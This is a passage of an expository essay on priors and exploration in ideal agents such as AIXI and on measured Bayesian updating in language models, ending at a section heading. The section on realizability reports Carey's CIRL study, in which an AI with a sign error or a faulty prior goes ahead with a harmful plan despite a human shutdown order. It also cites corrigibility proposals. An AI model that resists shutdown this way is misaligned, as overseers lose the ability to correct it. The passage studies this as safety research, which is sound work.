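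An agent may stop testing even when a test sacrifices little reward. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) describe an action that gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the hypothesis that the reward always stays at 0, and divides the rest among possible starting steps, giving later steps less. Each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before. At the first step, a test is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. But if a test fails at step 100, the probability that the reward will always stay at 0 rises to 102/103, and a further test is worth at most 0.46. The agent then stops testing, so if the rewards of 1 start at step 200, it never discovers them.

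### How to build a dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a suitably chosen prior can lock AIXI into almost any behaviour. The construction uses a computable policy π, an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a small number ε, such as 0.01. The policy fixes the agent's action after every possible history, and it can be arbitrary.

The next step is to define a new environment, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives exactly the same probabilities as ξ. After the first departure from π, ν pays a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

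ξ' = 1/2 × ν + ε/2 × ξ

(The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows.)

While the agent keeps bowing, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so their relative shares never change. With ε at 0.01, ν keeps about 99% and ξ about 1%. Skipping a bow earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. The value of bowing is whatever ξ predicts for an agent that bows. By the theorem, whenever this value is above ε, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one. An agent with this prior will therefore keep bowing as long as it expects more than about 1% of the maximum reward for doing so.

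This can happen even when every environment has a positive prior. The mixture ξ gives weight to every environment in the class, including those where nobody cares about bowing, and ξ' keeps a fraction of that weight. Leike also gives a version with explicit reweighting, which pairs each environment with a copy that behaves identically under π but punishes any departure, and moves 99% of the environment's weight to the copy. Every environment keeps at least 1% of its original prior, so a machine that only predicts would lose at most 6.6 extra bits by using this prior, the same limit as for the orange sky, but the agent can lose nearly all of its reward.

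A prior with a simple dogma easily passes a check that its universal machine is close to a standard one. Leike and Hutter calculate that with ε at 0.01, a program for the standard machine needs only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Translation in the other direction takes about as many bits as describing the standard machine, π and ε. Leike and Hutter say that we should regard such machines as unnatural, but they have no general definition of a natural machine. Requiring short translations only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

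They also construct an indifference prior, for an agent that counts reward only from its first m steps. The prior's universal machine scrambles each of the agent's actions with a fresh random bit before the environment receives it. Whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive either of the two possible actions. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

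### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Changing the universal machine changes the number of errors a Solomonoff predictor makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such invariance theorem holds for AIXI. In their example, a task gives a reward of 1 for each bit the agent predicts correctly. If the policy π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π earns an average reward of 1/3, less than it would earn by tossing a coin.

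Their results also weaken earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. One was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But this is true of every policy. To dominate policy A, policy B would have to act differently from A after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent takes A's action and 0 if it takes any other. B does worse there, so it doesn't dominate A.

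A second claim is that AIXI is the upper bound of the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages a policy's reward over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents this as true by definition, but it holds only if the agent and the measure use the same prior. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a version of the measure that uses a different prior, because π, the policy the dogmatic prior makes it follow, could be one of the worst. Conversely, the policy of doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable prior. Suppose 99.9% of the prior goes to an environment where the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. Every deterministic policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever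 it does afterwards.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap between its expected reward and the best available from its current position goes to zero when averaged over time. This would have made the choice of prior less important. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010 by showing that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point and cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example.

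In any environment in its class, AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy still converges to the true value. AIXI also succeeds at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward, because the threat of later punishment can't influence it. A Bayesian agent converges to optimal behaviour if its hypotheses are all ergodic Markov decision processes and it looks ever further ahead. In these environments the agent can always get back to any earlier state, so they don't allow the lasting punishment that a dogmatic prior relies on.

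### Making the agent explore

Leike and Hutter trace these failures to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before it has learned much, so it relies on its prior and takes actions that never test it. The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized its expected reward.

Occasional random actions aren't enough in general environments. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that acts randomly with probability 1/t at step t. Suppose an action has an unusual effect only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions across those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so the agent may never see the effect.

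Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) explores in bursts. It starts a burst whenever it expects exploration to change its beliefs by more than a threshold that falls over time, and during the burst it chooses the actions that it expects to change its beliefs most. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts become rarer. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable, averaged over time, goes to zero. Inq, an agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), has the stronger guarantee that the gap goes to zero without averaging.

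Thompson sampling is a simpler method, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. If the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the button being harmful, one draw in ten on average is an environment where the button is harmless, so the chance that the agent hasn't pressed it after 50 draws is about 0.5%. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best available goes to zero in every environment in the class. The posterior of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and becomes familiar with its best policy. If another environment wrongly predicts that a different policy would do better, the agent eventually draws that environment, tries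 the policy and finds that the prediction is wrong.

The theorem gives no rate, and the learning can be slow. Leike and colleagues describe a row of levers in which the first always gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown lever gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose there are 1,001 levers and the first gives 0.99. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that maximises expected reward pulls the first lever every time and gives up 10 units of reward. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 of the other levers and gives up about 500 units. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared such agents in a simulated maze with a single source of reward. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found the source within the first 50 steps, and it took much longer to get started than an approximation of AIXI. It still did better than an ordinary learning algorithm that explored at random.

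Rewarding an agent for curiosity can also fail. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that rings once or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses either to keep a display of random digits and colours running or to leave it off and inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The agent learns nothing from the display because it already knows the probabilities. But Viteri and colleagues prove that a bonus for rarely seen observations makes the agent choose the display if the bonus counts over at least 64 steps, and that two bonuses for surprising observations do so at every discount rate. In Aslanides's maze, agents rewarded for surprising observations got stuck watching noise, while an agent rewarded for information gain explored normally.

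### When some mistakes are permanent

Exploration seems to solve the problem when the fear is false. If the button really does ruin everything, the Thompson sampler will still almost certainly press it, and will receive no reward from then on. An agent with good reason to assign probability 0.9 to that outcome is right not to press. Before the test, this agent has the same evidence as one whose fear is unfounded, so no exploration rule can serve both well.

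Asymptotic optimality does not count this loss because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap where every action gives zero reward is therefore optimal by definition. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains a large reward. Their proof that the average reward lost per step goes to zero assumes that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes.

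Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about any strongly asymptotically optimal agent in a world where its value doesn't approach the maximum. For every event, with probability 1, either the event eventually happens or the agent eventually loses any recognisable chance to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or ends up unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that couldn't cause its own destruction would have lost most of its normal abilities. They also prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

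The proof depends on the size of the hypothesis space. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action 1,000 times, always with a bad result. Some computable environment fits this experience but gives the maximum reward forever after the 1,001st attempt. The agent has to perform well in that environment too, so it can't stop trying. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%, and it must keep trying after that. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity.

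Cohen and colleagues therefore think it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. Their alternative is Mentee, an agent that explores by letting a mentor, possibly a human, choose its actions. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. In a small simulated world with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

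Mentee would learn what the untested button does if the mentor pressed it, but otherwise might never find out. Relying on a mentor seems the most sensible of the remedies when mistakes are permanent, because someone with outside knowledge decides which risks to take, though it is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

### What realizability adds

The regret bound also limits an agent's prediction loss, even without realizability. But it covers only the results of actions the agent takes, so it doesn't limit lost reward.

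The guarantees for BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and Mentee assume that the true environment has a positive prior. An example shows what can happen when it doesn't. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.3 per step, and pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Like the reasoner with the misjudged coin, the agent considers only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 possible, and gives them equal priors. The true probability is 0.45, so the agent should always pull the lever.

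At first the agent pulls the lever. But failures are slightly more common than wins, so the odds shift towards the hypothesis that the lever's average reward is only 0.2. Once the agent is confident enough in that hypothesis, it switches to the safe action for good. It then loses 0.15 in reward per step, or about 150,000 over a million steps, although its log loss stays within the regret bound. Thompson sampling doesn't solve this. An agent using it keeps returning to the lever, but the results usually strengthen its belief in the 0.2 hypothesis, so it returns less and less often.

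An agent with the wrong hypotheses can also ignore human correction. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies AIs that learn what a human wants from the human's instructions. Earlier theorems had shown that such an AI has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that shutting down is better. In Carey's main example, a plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and shutting down is worth 0. One AI in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates these values as 2 and 54. Since both are above 0, it goes ahead whatever the human orders. Carey notes that an erroneous prior would cause the same problem "with trivial modification". For example, if the AI gives zero probability to every goal on which the plan is harmful, no order can persuade it to stop. Forcing the AI to obey helps only if it can't avoid the situations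 where the shutdown button works. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI of this kind does respect shutdown under certain conditions, including that the human never requests a shutdown unnecessarily and that the AI knows what the human has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes separate safety rewards that always take priority over the task reward.

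## Measured priors and updating in language models

Unlike AIXI and the other ideal agents, a language model does not start from a prior that someone has written down. It is a neural network trained to predict the next token, or piece of text. Its design favours some patterns before training, and its training data then give it default expectations. Researchers have measured both and tested whether text in a prompt shifts the default expectations as Bayes' rule requires.

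### What a network favours before training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the formula fits the data. If we set the weights at random instead, the network still computes some function, and the probability of getting each function is a kind of prior.

Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work Sterkenburg discusses, measured this prior for networks that take several yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. With seven inputs, there are 128 possible cases and 2^128 possible functions. If all the functions were equally probable, learning the answers to 100 cases would not help predict the other 28. But random networks are more likely to compute regular functions. A function's prior probability roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity. Mingard and colleagues estimated complexity from how much a standard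 compression method shortens the function's table of answers.

*From SLT to AIT*, an essay from the AI research company Goodfire, derives a bound on prediction loss for a prior of this kind. Suppose a reasoner starts with a uniform prior over all settings of the weights within some range and updates it by Bayes' rule. If a fraction v of the settings make almost the same predictions as some good setting, the reasoner's total log loss exceeds that setting's loss by at most −log2 v bits, plus a small allowance for the differences in their predictions. If v is 2^-1,000, the excess is at most about 1,000 bits. This is the earlier regret bound with v in place of a hypothesis's prior probability.

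Real training adjusts one setting of the weights step by step, so the bound describes an idealised learner. The essay also leaves open how closely a prior over weights resembles a prior over programs. Many networks can't simulate a general computer, although a computer with enough memory can simulate a network. Even for transformers, the usual design for language models, the essay doesn't prove that the two priors are roughly equivalent.

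### The training data as a prior

A network can also learn to update within a single prompt, without any change to its weights. Suppose its training data are sequences of coin tosses, 90% from fair coins and 10% from double-headed ones. Among the sequences that begin with three heads, 47% come from double-headed coins, and about 74% continue with a fourth head. Predicting a fourth head with that probability gives the network the lowest log loss. Bayes' rule gives the same probability if the double-headed coin has a prior of 0.1, which the network learns from the mix of training data.

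Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that this works for any mix of tasks, provided the network can represent the right predictions and training finds them. In experiments they review, networks trained on coins whose bias changed at unknown moments came very close to the exact Bayesian method, with a difference in total log loss on the order of a hundredth of a bit over 256 tosses.

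If no training sequence came from a double-tailed coin, the ideal network would treat any run of tails as luck, however long. Genewein and colleagues note that no prompt can make such a network converge on a task that had zero probability in its training data. Real networks are less predictable outside their training data. After training on sequences of 256 steps, transformers failed badly on sequences of 1,024, while an older type of network got worse only gradually and the exact Bayesian method still worked well.

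Networks can also do better than expected. Any predictor can compress data to about as many bits as its log loss, and Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size and audio to 21.0%. PNG and FLAC, which are designed for images and audio, reached 61.7% and 30.3%. (These figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the data.)

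In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to use training data to give networks an approximation of the Solomonoff prior. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks on the output. Short programs come up more often, so the training data favour outputs that short programs can produce. To keep the computation finite, they limited the programs' length and running time and discarded those that printed nothing within the time limit.

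Most random programs print little of interest. Choosing each program symbol based on the two before it gave 137 times as many useful programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that such a bias preserves universality in the unlimited case, as long as every finite program keeps a positive probability and the probabilities shrink to zero as programs grow. Biasing the sampling then amounts to choosing a different universal machine, such as Folk instead of Plain. On a small scale, the trained networks could apply what they had learned to new tasks, such as reversing a string.

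Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models. They compare training on code, mathematics and literature to training on a biased but approximately universal set of programs, and suggest that language models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far. Mingard and colleagues also see a similarity to Solomonoff induction, since random networks allow every function but strongly favour simple ones.

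Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains why trained networks do well on new data. Every predictor favours what is simple by some standard, because any set of probabilities corresponds to some set of description lengths. A preference for functions that one compression method can shorten is therefore an assumption that suits some data and not others. He finds the measurement interesting and possibly significant, but thinks the useful question is which data this preference suits. The coin example supports his view, because the network does well there as a result of its training data resembling the data it later receives, and this explanation does not require a universal machine.

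### Default beliefs about a coin

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the priors of several small open models for a coin flip. They used 50 versions of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the continuation. Every model gave heads the higher probability.

Adding a sentence that stated how often the coin lands on heads had little effect on models trained only to predict text. They still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Models further trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%, but were still biased towards heads. Size made little difference in Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights.

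This default was hard to correct, but it may reflect how people write rather than a belief about coins. A model trained only on text learns how people continue a sentence, and people may write "heads" more often than "tails" whatever coin they have in mind. The form of the evidence also mattered. Three example tosses in the prompt improved the predictions significantly, though even 100 didn't eliminate the error.

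### How predictions change with evidence

Researchers can test whether a model updates like a Bayesian without knowing its prior. After two heads and one tail, a Bayesian who started with an evenly spread prior gives the next toss a 60% chance of heads. Another head would raise that to 67%, and a tail would lower it to 50%. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the 60% and 40% chances of a head and a tail, is again 60%. When the order of the data doesn't matter, every Bayesian's predictions have this property, called the martingale property.

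Falck and colleagues (2024) tested large language models for Bayesian behaviour and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network, so the violations measure how far real models fall short of one. *Everything Is Prediction* says the models only partially pass such tests, and notes that the order of the examples in a prompt also affects their predictions.

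Gupta and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They showed models 50 tosses of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, followed by 50 tosses with a 25% chance. A standard Bayesian keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, each with a small starting value, and predicts heads with a probability equal to the heads count's share of the total. The models' predictions fitted this rule better if both counts were multiplied by a factor γ before each new toss, where a γ of 1 means no forgetting. When γ is below 1, the total cannot exceed about 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of memory in tosses.

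| Model | γ, text prediction only | Memory | γ, after instruction training | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 tosses | 0.31 | 1.4 tosses |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 tosses | 0.47 | 1.9 tosses |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 tosses | 0.91 | 11.2 tosses |

Gupta and colleagues say that instruction training generally shortens the memory, but it lengthened Mistral's.

They attribute most of the models' errors to bad priors rather than bad updating. That is hard to establish from these data, because giving old tosses less weight isn't necessarily a mistake. A Bayesian who thinks a coin's bias might change should do the same, and in this experiment the bias did change. The same predictions could come from a faulty update or from a prior that allows the bias to change.

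Forgetting does more harm when weak evidence has to accumulate. In the earlier example of the aliens' box, an AI started with log-odds of −20 bits for a halting oracle against coincidence, and each correct answer added 1 bit. Suppose the log-odds also shrank by a factor of 0.88 before each answer, as Llama's counts did. The AI would favour the oracle after only 10 answers, because its prior would shrink too. But its log-odds would never exceed about 8.4 bits, or odds of roughly 330 to 1, however many correct answers followed.

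Later tests found errors in the size of the updates. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models (3 to 70 billion weights) a series of 100 coin tosses, one at a time, and asked them to predict each next toss. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

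The overshooting may partly result from how the question is asked. Someone certain a coin lands heads 75% of the time should answer "heads" every time if asked to predict the next toss. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 95% might therefore be choosing the best answer rather than overestimating the coin's bias. Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to write an answer, which isn't always the probability it would assign to the event.

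Other BayesBench tasks separate learning a hidden fact from using it. In one, a model saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. In another task, models judged who was at fault in conflicts described on Reddit. They favoured the narrator more when talking with that person than when only reading the same evidence.

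### Teaching a model to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could improve the updates. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user chose. The user has one of 624 possible sets of fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. An exact Bayesian that starts with equal priors for all 624 recommends the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing.

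Most models barely improved after the first round. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45% to 58%. Human participants, tested on some of the same users, went from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did giving them 30 rounds instead of five.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models further on example conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose. In the other, it made the exact Bayesian's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

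| Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian's guesses were better training data than the correct answers, probably because the early rounds contain too little evidence to determine the correct answer. A model trained on the correct answers therefore has to learn from choices it couldn't have predicted, while the Bayesian's guesses depend only on the evidence so far. Training on the Bayesian's guesses also improved recommendations for hotels and for real products in a web shop, where nobody had worked out an exact Bayesian solution.

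A model could imitate a Bayesian's choices without having internal states that correspond to a Bayesian's beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the trained Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The version trained on the Bayesian's guesses chose the same flight as the exact Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect either version. When the version trained on the Bayesian's guesses disagreed with the Bayesian, it usually leaned towards the Bayesian's second choice.

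Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs by fitting linear probes, simple formulas that estimate the exact Bayesian's probabilities from a model's internal activity. The probes worked best from the middle layers onward, and worked better on the model trained on the Bayesian's guesses. The researchers could give that model a chosen prior about the user and shift its recommendations by changing the activity in those layers, though no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect. Copying that model's beliefs into the other model made it more Bayesian, but still less Bayesian than the first.

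The probes offer a partial way to check an AI's prior before relying on it, as Bensinger wanted. But they found beliefs that the researchers already knew how to describe. How closely a model's decoded beliefs matched the Bayesian's also didn't predict how closely its choices matched, so reading a belief correctly isn't enough to know how the model will act on it.

None of these teams tested the most capable models of 2026. Gupta and colleagues point out that their method needs token probabilities, which the makers of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude don't release.

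### Irreducible and uncomputable hypotheses

The experiments also didn't include any hypothesis like the witch or the halting oracle. The models had to infer things like a coin's bias or a user's taste in flights, for which researchers can calculate the right answer and compare the model's answer with it. To do the same for an irreducible witch, researchers would first have to agree on the right prior, and the methods for assigning priors to irreducible hypotheses give different priors.

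Prediction tests can't show whether a model treats a mind as irreducible, because Carrier's two souls behave the same way. A probe might detect the difference in principle, but Tsvilodub and colleagues could fit theirs only because they had the correct beliefs from an exact Bayesian, and nobody has such a reference for irreducible minds. Asking a model how probable witches are has the same problem as asking how probable heads is. The answer may only reflect what people write about witches, which a model can learn without assigning any probability to their existence.

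The limits are clearer for uncomputable hypotheses. Fortnow (2026) argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that trained networks produce only computable probability distributions. The formula that usually turns a network's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so every finite text has a positive probability. That includes the sentence "this box is a halting oracle", but, as with the Solomonoff prior, the probability of the sentence isn't a prior probability that its claim is true.

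Real networks miss many computable patterns too. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator expands a short random key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Fortnow proves that if a network of the kind he describes predicts these strings at least as well as a fair coin would, it must assign almost exactly the same probabilities as a fair coin. With a 256-bit key and a million bits of output, the network would lose about a million bits. The Solomonoff predictor would lose only about 256 bits plus the length of the generator's program, because its prior doesn't penalise the time needed to find the key.

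## Designs that allow for hypotheses nobody wrote down

Dai's arguments suggest that every formal prior leaves out some hypothesis, so anyone who builds a reasoning machine has to decide how it should handle the missing ones. One option is to leave them out on purpose and check what remains. Another is to reserve some probability for them without describing them. A third is to replace the single prior with a set of probability distributions. A fourth is to stop looking for the true hypothesis and only try to predict as well as the best available predictor.

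### A hypothesis space small enough to check

Bensinger wanted a restricted hypothesis space because people have to check an AI's prior before they switch it on. They have limited time, so he thought they could safely extend the space in only some directions. He thought they should choose extensions that are likely to change the AI's decisions and that they can't safely leave to the AI.

By that standard, the witch who sours milk doesn't need a special formalism, because an ordinary program can describe her behaviour. The aliens' box is harder, because an AI restricted to computable hypotheses can learn to rely on the lamp but can never believe that the box is a halting oracle. Both cases use ordinary Bayesian updating.

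Some restrictions on what a program can represent are useful. Bensinger gives the example of TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976 that treated gravity as a character who moves other characters. In one story, Henry Ant fell into a river and his friend Bill Bird rescued him, but gravity also fell in and drowned because it couldn't swim and had no friends. A program that couldn't represent gravity as a swimmer would have avoided this error. Yet a similar restriction can be dangerous. If an AI can only represent the world as something that exchanges bits with it, it can't represent a volcano destroying it, and it will avoid volcanoes only if someone programmed it to.

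Bensinger also admitted that people might build their own era's mistakes into an AI. Around 1900, for example, they might have thought it safe to require that everything be made of atoms. Kokotajlo, a commenter, thought Bensinger had understated the worry. If our world is a simulation, and the universe running it follows laws nothing like modern physics, an AI hard-coded to consider only "physical" theories would do badly because the truth would be outside its hypothesis space.

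This objection is strong against a list of physical theories but weaker against the restriction to computable hypotheses. If the alien laws are computable, a single program can contain them, the simulation and our own physics, so the Solomonoff prior gives that scenario a positive weight. The prior also includes Xu's simulated manipulators, who likewise live in a universe with other laws. Builders who exclude such universes to keep out the manipulators also exclude Kokotajlo's simulation.

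A simple rule can also have consequences that a checker would miss. On the AXRP podcast, Kosoy gave the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. One hypothesis is that physics works as usual until every pixel goes black, and then a constant of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd, because the laws of physics would have to single out one camera. But a program that predicts the camera's output can express "every pixel is black" very briefly. If the exception takes 15 extra bits, the hypothesis has a prior about 1/33,000 that of ordinary physics, which is far too high for such a strange law.

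### A reserve for hypotheses that have no name

A designer could add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. This gives the truth some probability before anyone has thought of it. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something else is going on" doesn't determine that probability.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the problem of new hypotheses with a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. The probability of this result is 10^-10 if the kitchen takes the precautions and 0.00032 if it doesn't.

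Suppose she had given each kind of kitchen a prior of 45% and the catch-all 10%. Her conclusion depends almost entirely on a number she has no way to choose:

| Chance of five positives under the catch-all | Catch-all afterwards | Careless kitchen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.07% | 99.93% |
| 1 in 32 | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| Certain | 99.86% | 0.14% |

Wenmackers and Romeijn follow a suggestion that the philosopher Abner Shimony made in 1970 and give the catch-all no definite prior. They leave its likelihood undefined too. The inspector then can't calculate the probability of a careless kitchen, but she can still compare it with the probability of a careful one. Both probabilities have the same unknown denominator, which cancels in their ratio, so a careless kitchen is about 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one.

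Five positives are very improbable on either hypothesis, so the inspector thinks of a third, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. Wenmackers and Romeijn take the new hypothesis out of the catch-all, give it a prior as if it had been there from the start, and apply the old evidence to it. The ratio between the two old hypotheses stays the same. With equal priors for the named hypotheses, and supposing that one of them is true, the probabilities are:

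| Hypothesis | Chance of five positives | With two hypotheses | With three hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 10^-10 | 0.00003% | 0.00000001% |
| Careless kitchen | 0.00032 | 99.99997% | 0.03% |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | not considered | 99.97% |

The contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, although she has tested no more dishes.

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two ways of handling the catch-all. The "vocal" version keeps symbols for its unknown prior and likelihood in every calculation. The "silent" version omits the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on the truth being among the named hypotheses. They recommend using the silent version until a new hypothesis is proposed, switching to the vocal version to incorporate it, and then switching back.

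The drawback is that the reasoner never learns the absolute probability of any hypothesis. The inspector knows that contaminated strips are more probable than a careless kitchen, but not whether a careless kitchen has a probability above 0.01%. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation, but it is serious for an AI that has to act, because weighing a small chance of great harm against a likely benefit requires absolute probabilities. The AI could act as if one of its named hypotheses were true, but then the catch-all wouldn't make it any more cautious. The method also doesn't specify when to look for a new hypothesis or how to invent one.

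Giving the catch-all a definite prior creates another problem. The philosopher John Earman worried that later theories would get ever smaller shares of it. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth theory gets about 0.01%. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the catch-all's prior undefined, so it can't shrink in this way.

### Hypotheses made to fit the data

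A hypothesis that someone invents after seeing the data can fit them perfectly and still be worthless. Suppose someone flips a fair coin 20 times and then proposes that it was bound to produce exactly that sequence. This hypothesis makes the data about a million times as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis does. If a reasoner gives the invented hypothesis a prior of 1% and the fair-coin hypothesis 99%, the invented one ends up more than 10,000 times as probable as the other.

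A complexity penalty keeps a hypothesis from gaining credit merely because it was written to fit known results. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that the class of computable hypotheses already contains every reasonable one, so a "new" hypothesis h gets its prior of 2^-K(h) and the old evidence applies as usual. Here K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program for h. A program that lists 20 random binary results needs about 20 extra bits, which cancels the 20 bits it gains by predicting them. This approach works only for computable hypotheses.

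Wenmackers and Romeijn's method has no such built-in penalty. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that it loses the usual Bayesian guarantee that a reasoner's predictions will approach those of the true hypothesis. The reasoner can keep adding false hypotheses made to fit the data so far, replacing each one when new results refute it, and so may never conclude that the coin is fair.

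The paper's remedy restricts the priors of new hypotheses and removes their advantage on old data. The reasoner treats a new hypothesis as if it had given past results the same probabilities as the reasoner itself did. The hypothesis therefore starts at its prior and gains probability only from later predictions. This restores a version of the guarantee, but the inspector loses her quick insight. If she now gives contaminated strips 1% and a careless kitchen 99%, the first five positives don't count as evidence of contamination. Each further positive multiplies the odds of contamination by five, so she needs five more to become 97% sure of it.

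The catch-all handles the aliens' box fairly well. Wenmackers and Romeijn let it contain every probability distribution over the evidence, including those no program can calculate, so the oracle hypothesis is in it from the start. Someone who hears the aliens' claim can then give that hypothesis a positive prior. As before, only independently checked answers would count as evidence.

It helps less with the irreducible witch. In their framework, a hypothesis is only a set of probability distributions over evidence, so Carrier's two souls are the same hypothesis. To distinguish them, a reasoner would have to add a new kind of fact to its model of the world. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) studies a general updating rule that, like Wenmackers and Romeijn's, preserves the ratios between old probabilities where the evidence allows. It finds that, with rare exceptions, the rule becomes trivial when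 a reasoner discovers a new dimension of the world. If irreducible minds are such a dimension, the old probabilities may offer little guidance about them.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

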